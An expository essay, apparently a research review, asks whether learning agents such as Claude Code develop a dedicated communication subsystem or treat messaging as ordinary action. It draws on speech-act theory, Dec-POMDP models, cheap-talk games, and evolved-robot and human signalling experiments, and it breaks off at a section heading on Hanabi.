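# Communication as ordinary action: do general agents form a dedicated communication subsystem?

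## The claim and what a communication subsystem would be

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Many agents now work in teams and tell one another, for example, that a job is done, a plan has changed or a teammate should wait. It is an open question whether an agent needs separate machinery for communicating, or whether the machinery it uses to open files or steer a robot arm is enough. Psychologists and philosophers have debated a similar question about people for decades. For engineers, the answer affects whether they could inspect an agent's communication, or switch it off, without touching the rest of the agent.

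One example is Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic builds on its language model Claude. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists the agent's operations in a single table. `Read` opens a file, `Bash` runs a command such as a test suite, and `SendMessage` delivers text to another agent. Suppose one copy of Claude is restructuring a database while a second copy, in another window, waits to use it. The first copy makes the change with `Bash`, checks the log with `Read`, and then calls `SendMessage` to report that the change has finished. The same neural network chose all three steps by writing out a request for each.

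On one view, sending a message is one more action, receiving a message is one more observation, and a general learner can master both with the mechanisms it uses for everything else. The weak version of this claim is that an agent can learn to communicate without a dedicated communication subsystem. The strong version is that no such subsystem develops during training, even where nothing prevents it.

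The weak and strong claims need different evidence. A single agent that communicates well without a special part would establish the weak claim. The strong claim generalises over trained agents, so one clear exception would weaken it. That exception wouldn't refute the weak claim, because training might produce a special part for efficiency even if the agent could communicate without it.

Components that a designer builds in by hand do not count against either form of the claim. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the typical agent in experiments of that period as having one component for processing images, one for generating a string of symbols, and one for interpreting incoming strings. The agent had the last two, which handle messages, because researchers built them in.

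### How a language model acts

In researchers' terms, an agent receives an observation, which shows only part of the world's state. A policy, usually a neural network, maps what the agent has observed to an action, and a reward scores the result. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, formalizes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, written $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \mathcal{O} \rangle$. The symbols stand for the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, a discount on later rewards, and the observations. At step $t$ the agent receives $o_t$ and picks $a_t$ using its policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The world then moves to a new state with probability $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1}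 \mid s_t, a_t)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward. The list has no separate entry for messages, so an outgoing message has to be an action $a_t$, and an incoming one has to be part of an observation $o_t$.

A language model produces its actions one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary; the surrounding program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), another paper on training agents, gives the arithmetic. If $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history up to step $t$, the probability that the model writes the text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

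$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(w_i \mid \mathcal{H}_t, w_{<i}).$$

For a tool call, which is structured text that software will execute as an operation, the probability is

$$P_\theta(f_k \mid \mathcal{H}_t) \cdot \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_\theta(\mathrm{arg}_j \mid \mathcal{H}_t, f_k, \mathrm{arg}_{<j}).$$

The model first produces the tool's name, $f_k$, and then its arguments, each depending on what came before. Both formulas use $P_\theta$ with the same weights.

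According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." A program outside the network picks out the request, carries it out and places the result in the conversation, where the model reads it as more text. Messages arrive the same way. In the example from Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the second copy of Claude reads the news about the database between two of its own tool calls, as plain text with the sender's name attached.

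Software can handle messages like any other action even if the network has a dedicated subsystem for them. The network could write every message with weights that it uses for nothing else, and the stream of tokens would look the same. The special rules that Anthropic's Claude Code applies to messages aren't evidence about the network either, because they are precautions in the surrounding program. Claude Code tells the receiving model that a message came from another session and not from the user, and a message can never approve a permission request.

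The format of an output is also a poor guide to whether it is a message. Researchers can define a *message action* as any output whose effect is that another agent observes it, and an *environment action* as an output that changes the world in some other way. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, instead separates free text, meant for people or machines to interpret, from structured actions, which fetch information or alter the state of an environment. A call to `SendMessage` is a structured action that serves the purpose of free text. A note in a shared file is a message only if it reaches another agent.

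### Channel, language and communicating

Disputes about communication machinery often run together a channel in the interface, machinery for language, and machinery for communicating.

A dedicated channel is an input and output path that carries only messages. `SendMessage` is close to one in software, but the network itself handles messages in the same token stream as everything else. A channel can exist without communication. Suppose an experimenter gives two simple agents a line along which one can pass symbols to the other. The symbols may carry plenty of information about what the sender sees, but, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, the receiver could be ignoring them. The agents can also have this channel without a grammar or any model of each other.

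Machinery for language covers grammar and the meanings of words. A network that learns to fill in missing words in old novels needs much of it, even though the task involves no communication with another agent.

Machinery for communicating covers deciding whom to tell what, modelling what the audience already knows, and weighing what others say. Mazzarella discusses the last of these, called epistemic vigilance, in *Pragmatics, modularity and epistemic vigilance*, along with where comprehension belongs in the mind. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson (2002) give an example of communication that needs neither words nor a channel. A guest holds up a full glass to show the host that there is no need to open another bottle. The glass is there for drinking, and no code pairs a full glass with that meaning, so the host has to work out what the guest intends.

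Brain injury can impair a person's language without taking away their ability to communicate. People with aphasia, a language impairment that most often follows a stroke, generally still know what they want to say, according to *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition*, and they use gesture or drawing when they can't say it. In ordinary conversation, the same sentence can also communicate different things. "Can you repair this bike?", an example from *Theory of Mind and the brain substrates*, may be a question about somebody's skills or a polite request. The grammar and word meanings are the same in both cases, so the listener has to work out which one the speaker intends.

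Communication need not be that sophisticated. Sperber and Wilson give the example of bees, which dance to indicate the direction and distance of nectar. The dance is a pure code, and neither the dancer nor its audience has to attribute intentions to the other. A trained agent might likewise have only a code for a handful of situations.

A *communication subsystem* is a part of a trained agent that the agent needs in order to communicate, whatever the medium, but does not need for comparable tasks that involve no communication. If damage to a part stops Claude from writing sentences but Claude can still alert a colleague by renaming a file, that part served language rather than communication in general. "Needs" refers to the particular agent as training left it, because an agent may come to depend on a part that another, equally able agent never developed.

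### What counts as a module

Psychologists call a semi-independent part of the mind a module, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word its strictest sense in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, runs automatically, works fast, is informationally encapsulated, and has intermediate steps that the rest of the mind cannot access. Its outputs are shallow, its place in the brain is fixed, it breaks down in characteristic ways, and it develops on a characteristic schedule. Fodor required only most of these, to an appreciable degree, but he gave encapsulation special weight. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing different ways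 look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system cannot use the measurement.

Fodor, the best-known advocate of mental modules, counted perception and language among them but excluded reasoning and belief formation, since anything a person knows might bear on what to believe. Vaccargiu (2024) explains in *Pragmatics and modularity* that, on Fodor's scheme, interpreting a speaker falls to the general part of the mind, because it requires forming a belief about what the speaker meant from context of any kind. Fodor's language module therefore covers grammar, and he has no separate module for communicating.

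Sperber and Wilson disagree, and their reasons are the main theoretical case for a dedicated subsystem. An observer can explain an ordinary action by asking what effect the person could have both foreseen and wanted, and taking that to be the aim. Someone who picks up an umbrella, for example, probably wants to stay dry. With an utterance, the effect the speaker wants is for the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention, so the hearer can't identify that effect without already knowing the intention. The hearer also can't list the possible meanings and choose one, because a sentence has too many. On this account, hearers instead use a shortcut that suits only communication. They try interpretations in order of ease and stop at the first that is as relevant as they had reason to expect. The shortcut is sound because a speaker who claims someone's attention implies that the message deserves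 it, whereas clouds and log files come with no such assurance. A defender of the weak claim can accept all of this and reply that a general learner could acquire the shortcut from experience, as it does the quirks of a compiler.

Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, propose a looser notion of module based on functional specialisation. On their account, a module is something that does a particular job on particular kinds of input, and whether it is also automatic or encapsulated depends on the job. They compare modules to bodily organs such as skin, the liver and the eye, which are all specialised even though no checklist of features would fit them all.

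The looser notion is more useful for trained networks, because some of Fodor's marks would settle the question before anyone looked inside. A standard language model passes every token through the same sequence of layers, so speed cannot be used to distinguish writing a message from editing a file. Later layers can also use what earlier ones computed, which makes strict encapsulation unlikely for any skill. But the looser notion applies so widely that Barrett and Kurzban, who regard many brain systems as modular, consider the yes-or-no question unhelpful. In a network, functional specialisation has to mean that some part matters much more for one kind of task than for another of similar difficulty. This specialisation comes in degrees, and a communication subsystem is at the far end of the scale.

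The usual test for a separate subsystem is double dissociation, which Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber described a pair of patients with damage in different places, one who does badly on a first task but normally on a second, and another who shows the reverse. The first patient alone proves little, because the first task may simply be easier to disrupt. For example, if writing a helpful message is harder for a network than opening a file, almost any damage would affect its messages first. The second patient rules out that explanation by doing normally on the first task and badly on the second.

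Even a full double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules. Davies treats that conclusion as an inference to the best available explanation, and notes that computer models of the mind have widened the range of rival explanations. Neuropsychologists must assume that damage only removes parts and never prompts the brain to build new ones. Researchers can be sure of this in a network if they disable part of it and do no further training. But neuropsychologists also assume that healthy people share one mental layout, which is a less safe assumption for networks because two training runs may produce different layouts.

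### What each side predicts

The two sides would expect different behavior from the agent that finished the database change if researchers disabled the part of its network that matters most for `SendMessage`.

| Task for the damaged agent | If communicating is ordinary action | If there is a communication subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files and run tests of matched difficulty | Suffers about as much as messaging | Goes on nearly as before |
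| Alert a colleague by another route, such as renaming a file | Depends on the skills that route calls for | Fails |
| Write the same sentence in a private log | Suffers along with messaging | Succeeds |
| Predict silently which file a colleague will edit next | Suffers if messaging drew on the same skill | Succeeds |

The private log controls for language, because it uses the same words without an audience. Silent prediction controls for mind-reading in general. An agent may need a model of its colleagues to compete with them or keep out of their way, and a part that also serves those purposes is broader than a communication subsystem. Sperber and Wilson make a similar distinction for people, placing their comprehension module within a larger capacity for mind-reading as a specialised part of it.

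Both sides can accept separate machinery for language, such as the network of brain areas that neuroscientists associate with language in humans. Finding units in a model that handle grammar would therefore not refute either side. The weak claim makes no prediction about the table, since it concerns only what an agent could do without. It would be in doubt if general learners with no built-in message parts repeatedly failed to communicate where agents with such parts succeeded.

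The table omits the possibility that a network could follow a special procedure for messages with weights that it also uses for everything else. Vaccargiu separates three meanings of "module": a body of knowledge about one domain, a procedure that works only in that domain, and a distinct piece of hardware. The theory behind Sperber and Wilson's module commits them to a procedure but leaves open where in the brain it runs. Ablation, the disabling of chosen parts, would find no subsystem in such a network, even though the agent would still treat messages as a separate class.

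## Why theory can treat a message as an action

In work published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some sentences perform an act instead of stating a fact. A person who says "I hereby suggest you leave" has made a suggestion, and it would be odd to call the sentence true or false. Like a physical act, it can fail, for example if the speaker chooses the wrong circumstances. Austin also claimed that every utterance involves three acts: producing meaningful words, doing something with them such as requesting or warning, and having an effect on the listener such as persuading or frightening them. Speakers do not directly control that effect, since a listener can recognise that something is being asserted and still not believe it.

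### Requests as steps in a plan

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, put this idea into a form a computer could plan with. Planning programs of the time described each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Given a goal, the planner found an action that would achieve it, made that action's unmet preconditions new goals, and worked backwards until no goals remained. Cohen and Perrault added speech acts to the same library of actions as physical acts.

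| Act | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE | The agent is at the starting place and wants to make the move | The agent is at the destination |
| REQUEST | The speaker believes the hearer can do the act, and wants to make the request | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the act done |
| INFORM | The speaker believes the statement, and wants to inform the hearer | The hearer believes that the speaker believes the statement |

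In their main example, the planning system is in a room with John and wants him outside. A MOVE by John would achieve that, and its first precondition holds because he is already in the room. But as far as the system knows, he does not want to leave, so it looks for a step that would make him want to. The library contains a linking step with that effect, provided John believes that he can leave and that the system wants him to. A REQUEST produces the second belief, and its preconditions already hold, so the plan is complete. The same search can also find a plan in which the system instead informs John that it wants him to leave.

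This scheme makes some supposed rules of conversation unnecessary. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, required that a request not be for something the hearer is obviously going to do anyway. Cohen and Perrault didn't need to build that in, because if the system believed that John already wanted to leave, the precondition would hold and the planner would stop before it reached a request. For the same reason, a planner won't open a door that is already open.

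Modern learning agents have no predefined set of communicative acts with meanings attached. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes a message from such an agent as a learned speech act, whose value is its contribution to long-term reward, coordination or shared beliefs. Agents trained from scratch have to use trial and error to develop the conventions that give their messages meaning, whereas Austin's speakers could rely on the conventions of their language.

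### Rewriting messages as actions and observations

The mathematics of agent teams gives a more exact version of the claim. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, extends the single-agent process to several agents that share one reward but see different parts of the world. Seuken and Zilberstein (2008), in *Formal models and algorithms for decentralized decision making under uncertainty*, define it as

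$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{\Omega_i\}, O, R, T \rangle.$$

$S$, $P$ and $R$ are the states, transition probabilities and reward, as for a single agent, but $P$ and $R$ depend on the agents' joint action. The new elements are the set of agents $I$, separate actions $A_i$ and observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent, and the number of steps $T$. $O$ gives the probability of what the agents observe after acting. Each agent's policy can use only the history of its own observations.

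A second model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds an alphabet of messages $\Sigma$ and a cost $C_\Sigma$ for each message. One special message, the null message, stands for silence and costs nothing. At each step the agents act, observe the result, and then send messages that everyone receives at once. If $R_A$ is the reward for the joint action $\vec a$ and $\sigma_i$ is the message from agent $i$, the total reward is

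$$R(\vec a, s', \vec\sigma) = R_A(\vec a, s') - \sum_{i} C_\Sigma(\sigma_i).$$

In this model each agent has two policies, one for choosing actions and one for choosing messages. Both take the agent's past observations and the messages it has received as input.

Seuken and Zilberstein show how to convert any problem of the second kind into one of the first:

1. Split every time step into two halves. Each state $s$ becomes a pair of states, $\langle s,0\rangle$ for acting and $\langle s,1\rangle$ for communicating, and the number of steps doubles to $2T$.
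2. Add the messages to each agent's list of actions, so that $A_i' = A_i \cup \Sigma$.
3. Add every possible combination of messages to the list of things the team can observe.
4. Let physical actions change the world as before, while also moving the team into the communicating half: $P'(\langle s',1\rangle \mid \langle s,0\rangle, \vec a) = P(s' \mid s, \vec a)$. Messages leave the world alone and return the team to the acting half with certainty.
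5. After a physical action, let the agents observe what they would have observed before. After a round of messages, let them observe exactly those messages.
6. Pay the old reward $R_A$ for physical actions, and charge $\sum_i C_\Sigma(\sigma_i)$ for messages.
7. Attach an infinite penalty to sending a message in the acting half or taking a physical action in the communicating half.

The printed proof has two small errors. Step 6 omits the minus sign on the message costs. Step 7 makes the penalty depend on which half comes next, but an action in the wrong half leaves the team where it was, so the penalty never applies. The penalty should depend on the half in which the agents act. The conversion in the other direction is trivial, because a Dec-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP-Com with an empty alphabet.

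After the conversion, each agent has one list of actions and one policy. A joint policy that scores above a given threshold exists in the new problem exactly when one exists in the old, so Seuken and Zilberstein call the two models equivalent. In both, deciding whether such a policy exists is NEXP-complete even for two agents, which means no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The choice between the models is therefore a matter of convenience. Seuken and Zilberstein recommend the one with explicit messages for comparing types of communication, and the more compact one for anyone who sees no difference between messages and other actions.

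Neither model assigns a meaning to a message. Oliehoek and Amato (2016) explain in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* that sending message A simply causes other agents to observe something, and their next actions can depend on it. Finding the best joint policy determines what A means, along with the rest of the agents' behavior.

### When a message is worth sending

Suppose a prize worth 1 to a team of two is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The sender can see which door it is, and the receiver has to choose one. Without a message the receiver guesses, and the team earns 0.5 on average. If the sender names the door at a cost of $c$, and the receiver understands, the team earns $1-c$. Sending pays when

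$$1 - c > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, when } c < 0.5.$$

Oliehoek and Amato describe the value of communication as the expected value of communicating minus the expected value of staying silent. In the two-door problem, it is $0.5 - c$.

The sender would make the same comparison for any other action. If it could fetch the prize itself but would lose $d$ in doing so, it would compare $0.5$, $1-c$ and $1-d$ and choose the option with the largest value. It would also account for uncertainty as it would with any other action. A sender whose view of the doors is right only 80 per cent of the time should expect $0.8 - c$ from a message, so it should send one only if $c$ is at most 0.3.

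The threshold of 0.5 applies when a receiver who hears nothing guesses. If the two agents can plan their policies together, the sender can speak only when the prize is behind the left door, and the receiver can take silence to mean the right door. The receiver then always finds the prize, and the team loses $c$ only half the time, so it earns $1 - c/2$ on average. This beats guessing for any $c$ below 1. Silence becomes a message because of the policy the agents share, which illustrates how solving the problem also determines what messages mean.

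### Messages that the receiver ignores

The sender earns $1-d$ for fetching the prize whatever the receiver would have done, but earns nothing for naming the door unless the receiver responds. Economists study an extreme case called cheap talk, in which messages are free and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter a great deal because people act on them.

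Messages can also be worthless just because both sides expect them to be. If the receiver ignores messages about the doors, the sender gains nothing by making them accurate and may as well send them at random. If the sender does send them at random, the receiver is right to ignore them. Neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin call it the babbling equilibrium and note that every cheap-talk game has one. If sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, the sender in the two-door problem stays silent and the receiver keeps guessing.

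Farrell and Rabin illustrate the loss with a company that is hiring Sally, who may have high or low ability. Both Sally and the company want her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If the two levels of ability are equally likely, honest talk gives Sally an average payoff of 1.5 and the company 2. If the company ignores what she says, its best choice is always to offer the undemanding job, and the averages fall to 0.5 for Sally and 1.5 for the company.

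If Sally would prefer the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the company has no reason to listen. Shared interests are therefore important. In the limiting case of a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium is uninformative, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give a more formal reason to expect informative communication. They study games in which higher states never lead to lower messages, and higher messages never lead to lower actions. Under a standard technical condition,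 repeatedly discarding dominated strategies leaves a single, informative equilibrium, and players who repeatedly best-respond to each other reach it.

Agents that learn to communicate from scratch have no established meanings to rely on. *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a message can't earn reward until a listener knows how to use it, and a listener has nothing to learn from until messages carry information. A language model, by contrast, has learned the ordinary meanings of words before it joins a team.

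Physical actions can depend on a partner as well. Oliehoek and Amato describe robots that clear rubbish from an office, where a large bin needs more than one robot to carry it. A robot that grips the bin alone achieves nothing, so two robots could get stuck never trying. But physics determines what happens when both robots lift, whereas the receiver's policy alone determines what a message achieves. Two agents could therefore swap their words for "left" and "right" and do just as well, which would not be true if they swapped lifting and dropping.

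### The case for shared computation, and the reply

The main theoretical argument for treating communication as ordinary action is that choosing a message uses information the agent needs anyway. The sender in the two-door problem needs a belief about where the prize is, a goal of obtaining it, and a prediction of what each option will lead to. It would need the same belief and goal to fetch the prize itself. A separate communication subsystem would have to duplicate this information or receive it from the rest of the agent, and would then have little to do except choose a signal. Cohen and Perrault's planner shows that this sharing is feasible, because it uses one model of the world and one search procedure to produce both the request and the movement the request is meant to bring about.

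One reply is that communication takes extra work, beginning with modelling the audience. A programming agent that wants to ask a colleague whether a database change has finished must represent that the colleague knows the answer, even though the agent doesn't. Cohen and Perrault had to add new kinds of informing act to their planner to handle questions like this. Deception requires more, because a successful liar needs three levels of belief. The liar must believe that the listener believes that the liar believes the opposite of what the liar really believes. A listener who suspects the lie needs four levels. Some philosophers hold that ordinary conversation rests on mutual belief, in which the levels never end, although a program can represent that with a finite structure.

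Agents that communicate must also learn shared conventions. Cope and McBurney study an agent that must join an established team after seeing only a record of its interactions. The agent can practise getting around the environment alone before joining, but it can't work out the team's code that way, because any reshuffling of the symbols would have served the team equally well. They propose measuring the two skills separately. To measure how much communication contributes, they block messages and record the drop in reward. To detect environmental skills, they hide an agent's private observations from the part that chooses environment actions, but still let the agent use them to compose messages. This is easy to do because the designers gave the agents separate outputs for messages and for other actions.

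Communication requires audience modelling and conventions, but other actions can require them too. A footballer who feints to the left relies on what a defender believes about the footballer's intentions, and need not send a message. People walking towards each other in a corridor need a convention about which side to take. An agent that competes with others and moves among them would therefore have uses for both abilities outside communication. A team's particular code is harder to reuse, since knowing that a certain symbol means "left door" helps only with messages. A network could still store this specialised knowledge in weights that also serve other purposes, though separate weights might have an advantage if learning to communicate disrupted the network's other skills.

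The planning argument is also stronger for sending messages than for understanding them. Cohen and Perrault left out how a speaker puts a request into words and postponed how a hearer recognises the speaker's intention. In their deliberately crude model of persuasion, John comes to want to leave as soon as he believes that he can and that the system wants him to. Sperber and Wilson base their case for a dedicated module on how hearers recognise intentions, so the success of a planner that skips this step does little to answer them.

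### What equivalence leaves open

Converting a Dec-POMDP-Com to a Dec-POMDP preserves the rewards that policies can achieve, but it does not constrain how a network computes a policy. Suppose two networks have learned the same policy for the converted two-door problem. One uses all its weights in both halves of every step. The other detects which half it is in, then uses one set of weights to choose a door or a separate set to choose a message. Disabling the second network's message weights would leave it able to open doors but unable to name them, while the first network has no separate message weights to disable. The original notation gives each agent two policies, but it does not show whether the network has separate parts for them, because a single network can compute both.

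The equivalence shows that a single policy over one list of actions can represent the best possible communication. This removes one objection to the weak claim, which is that an agent can learn to communicate without a dedicated subsystem. However, representing a policy is easier than learning it, and the babbling equilibrium is a specific reason learning might fail.

Cohen and Perrault similarly distinguished a theory of which plans make a speech act appropriate from a theory of how a person constructs or recognises those plans, and offered only the first. They did not claim that their program worked as people do, since that would require empirical evidence. They also doubted that a single account of the process would fit everyone, because each person might use a different method.

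## Agents that signal without any channel for signals

Agents that start without a shared code face the chicken-and-egg problem that Cope and McBurney describe. Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, argued that researchers had built this problem into their simulations. In earlier models of how communication evolves, each agent had signals that served only to communicate and sensors that detected only those signals. Neither could be useful before communication existed, so the models couldn't explain why either would evolve.

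Animals are in a better position. An animal gains by noticing that another is about to attack, even if the attacker doesn't intend to show it. The attacker's movements can later evolve into a threat display. A signal can also exploit a response that already exists. In one species of water mite, males court by shaking their legs, which triggers a response to vibration that females use to find prey.

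### Two robots and the question of who leads

Quinn built a simulation in which the agents had no channel for signals. Each agent was a simulated Khepera, a small cylindrical robot with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors. Two robots started within sensor range of each other and had ten seconds to move at least 25 cm, about ten times a robot's radius, without colliding or losing contact. The sensors reach just under 5 cm, so a robot that drives off is likely to lose its partner. Because the robots are round, a robot can't sense which way its partner is facing. One robot has to lead while the other follows, but nothing in the set-up assigns the roles.

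A neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm shaped the networks, including their size, connections and weights. Each run started with 180 random genotypes and lasted 2,000 generations. Every robot went through 90 trials with different partners. Both robots in a pair received the same score, which rose with the distance they covered and fell if they collided or lost contact. Quinn counted a run as successful if it consistently scored above 0.975 out of 1, and 27 of 30 runs did.

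In every successful run one robot led and the other followed, and neither had an inbuilt bias towards either role. In the run that Quinn analysed closely, both robots begin by rotating counter-clockwise. The first to face its partner drives up close and waits there, shuffling back and forth. Nolfi, in *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, repeats a reading of this shuffle as "after you". Once the partner has finished turning, it reverses away and the waiting robot drives after it, so the robot that aligns first becomes the follower. From a minority of starting positions the robots align at nearly the same time, and they settle the roles by a more complicated procedure that Quinn left aside.

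### One circuit for steering and signalling

After Quinn removed the parts of the network that had no function, two sensors and four neurons remained. One neuron fires constantly, driving the left wheel backwards and the right wheel forwards, so a robot that senses nothing rotates counter-clockwise.

Sensor 3, the right-hand sensor of the front pair, triggers the approach. Even weak activity in it makes a second neuron fire, which moves the robot forward. Since the robot isn't quite facing its partner, driving forward weakens the reading, so the robot starts rotating again and the sensor picks up the partner once more. Repeating this cycle moves the robot towards its partner in an arc.

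Sensor 0, in front of the left wheel, is normally the first to detect the partner during a turn. It suppresses the neuron that drives the robot forward. If it stays saturated for three time steps, it activates the other two neurons, and the robot backs away.

These reflexes produce the whole exchange. A robot that has approached its partner shuffles because sensor 0 makes it back off briefly when it gets too close, and sensor 3 makes it approach again. While the partner is still turning, the robot beside it saturates its sensor 0, as any object that close would, so the partner reverses and becomes the leader. If Quinn's description is right, a robot with the neuron that starts the reversal disabled would probably neither answer the signal nor keep its distance, and one with the neuron for forward movement disabled would neither signal nor follow.

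Nolfi doubts whether this is communication, and calls it a paradigm case of how hard it can be to separate communicative actions from others. When the robot drives up to its partner, the same output moves it and sends a message, so its outputs can't be sorted into message actions and environment actions. But driving up affects what the partner does next in a way that helps both robots, and Nolfi accepts that as enough to give an action communicative value.

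### From avoiding collisions to signalling

Quinn traced the signal back through the generations. By generation 20 the robots drove straight ahead with both motors on, which earned some reward for distance but soon separated them. Between generations 50 and 100 they began avoiding collisions, for example by stopping or turning. Robots that met head-on now tended to get stuck, edging towards each other and backing off.

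By generation 110 some robots had begun to reverse when a partner stayed close for long enough. This cleared the way for the partner to drive forward again, and the two moved off together, jerkily. For the next 260 generations or so the population contained one type that reversed and one that didn't, and two robots of the same type stayed stuck. The robots also began to circle and then to rotate when they sensed nothing, which made useful encounters more likely. The final routine, in which one kind of robot can take either role, took about another 1,000 generations to evolve.

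The behaviours had uses before they became signals and responses. Staying close without touching was a by-product of collision avoidance, and reversing helped only because the other robot already drove forward by default.

Quinn offered this as a proof of concept and didn't test which conditions it depended on. In *How do communication systems emerge?* (2012), Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues showed mathematically that a state without interaction can be stable even when both sides would benefit from communicating. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (2014), Blythe and Scott-Phillips then simulated agents that moved around a grid containing food and could switch on a light. Four evolving numbers determined how often an agent moved, whether it moved towards lights, how often it used its own light, and whether it did so when on food. When all four started at zero, communication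 never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each.

Communication could emerge if the agents already lit up on food or already moved towards lights. Starting with agents that lit up on food worked better, because roaming agents find more food by chance, so evolution favours movement even before any light indicates food. Lighting up has no benefit by itself. When Blythe and Scott-Phillips compensated for this difference, the two starting points did about equally well. The light has no use except as a possible signal, which makes it close to the kind of channel Quinn objected to. Communication failed to emerge when the agents started with neither behaviour, as Quinn's argument would predict.

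Agents that have a purpose-built signal may still convey information through their movements instead. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023), a sender and a receiver moved around a circle with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food. It could vary the strength of its signal, which the receiver could detect only when both were in the nest. Forty populations evolved for 25,000 generations, and none used signal strength to indicate the site. Senders reached the nest at different times depending on where the food was, and receivers evolved to use that timing, or the time the two spent in the nest together. The receivers still relied on their signal sensor to notice the sender.

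When Bernard and colleagues forced senders to move at a constant speed, all 40 populations came to use signal strength. Their receivers eventually spent 51 per cent of the scored time at the food instead of 47, but the populations took 42 times as many generations to beat the 20 per cent that receivers could achieve without communication. Populations that had settled on timing never switched to the better code. The review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that signalling through ordinary actions often performs worse than explicit messages, because each action has to serve both the task and the message.

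### People who can signal only by moving

Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, put people in a similar position. In their embodied communication game, two players each move a stick man around their own box of four coloured squares. Players see both stick men but only the colours in their own box, and they score a point if they finish on the same colour. The colours change at random every round, but the boxes always share at least one. Stick men travel only between the centres of squares, so players can't trace letters. The final score is the pair's longest run of consecutive points, which makes lucky guesses nearly worthless.

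Seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate, with final scores from 14 to 83, and the other five scored between 3 and 7. Most of the successful pairs first settled on a default colour, usually red, and went to it whenever they could. A player with no red square did something pointless, such as running back and forth along one side of the box, to mean "no red". The partner recognised the movement as a signal but couldn't tell which colour to choose instead. After enough rounds the pair agreed on a second colour, and the movement came to mean that colour. They then easily developed signs for the other two.

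In another version, after a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never available to both players in the next round, so going to the same colour every time couldn't work. Only two of 12 pairs succeeded, although any of the codes from the original game would have worked. Across both versions, 17 pairs made repetitive movements that looked like attempts to signal. Six of these pairs already had a default colour when they did so, and all six went on to communicate, compared with three of the other 11.

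Blythe and Scott-Phillips consider the game equivalent to their simulation's blank start, from which agents never communicated. They attribute the players' success to people's ability to show that they are trying to communicate, which draws on reasoning about others' intentions and beliefs. Sperber and Wilson would attribute part of this ability to a dedicated module. The game can't distinguish between these accounts because it records players' movements, not the mental mechanisms behind them. The fall from seven successful pairs to two suggests that it is much easier for people, as for Quinn's robots, to build a signal on an established habit.

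General social abilities could partly explain how a code spreads once signals exist. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) presents a model in which a population agrees on a code without any feedback about whether receivers understood. The agents need only behave predictably and tend to have the same topics in mind, and neither ability is specific to communication. However, the model supplies the signals and assigns the roles of signaller and receiver, so it doesn't explain how a movement first becomes a signal.

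### Pointing, guiding and pushing

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained agents in a simulated two-dimensional world where one agent's private goal might be to get another to a certain landmark. A single policy controlled an agent's movements and gaze and, in the main experiments, also produced abstract symbols that the other agents could observe.

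Mordatch and Abbeel then disabled the symbols. When agents could see each other's gaze, the sender looked at the landmark and the recipient went to it. When they couldn't see gaze, the sender travelled to the landmark to guide the recipient there. When the recipient could observe neither the sender's gaze nor its movement, the sender pushed the recipient to the target. Pushing achieves the goal without communication, which fits the view that a message is one means among several.

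The paper illustrates these strategies but gives no success rates for them. The agents also learned each strategy under its own restriction, so the results don't show whether an agent that already used symbols could switch to gaze without retraining. Such a switch would be better evidence that the same part of the network is used for several media.

### Hanabi and the meaning of an ordinary move

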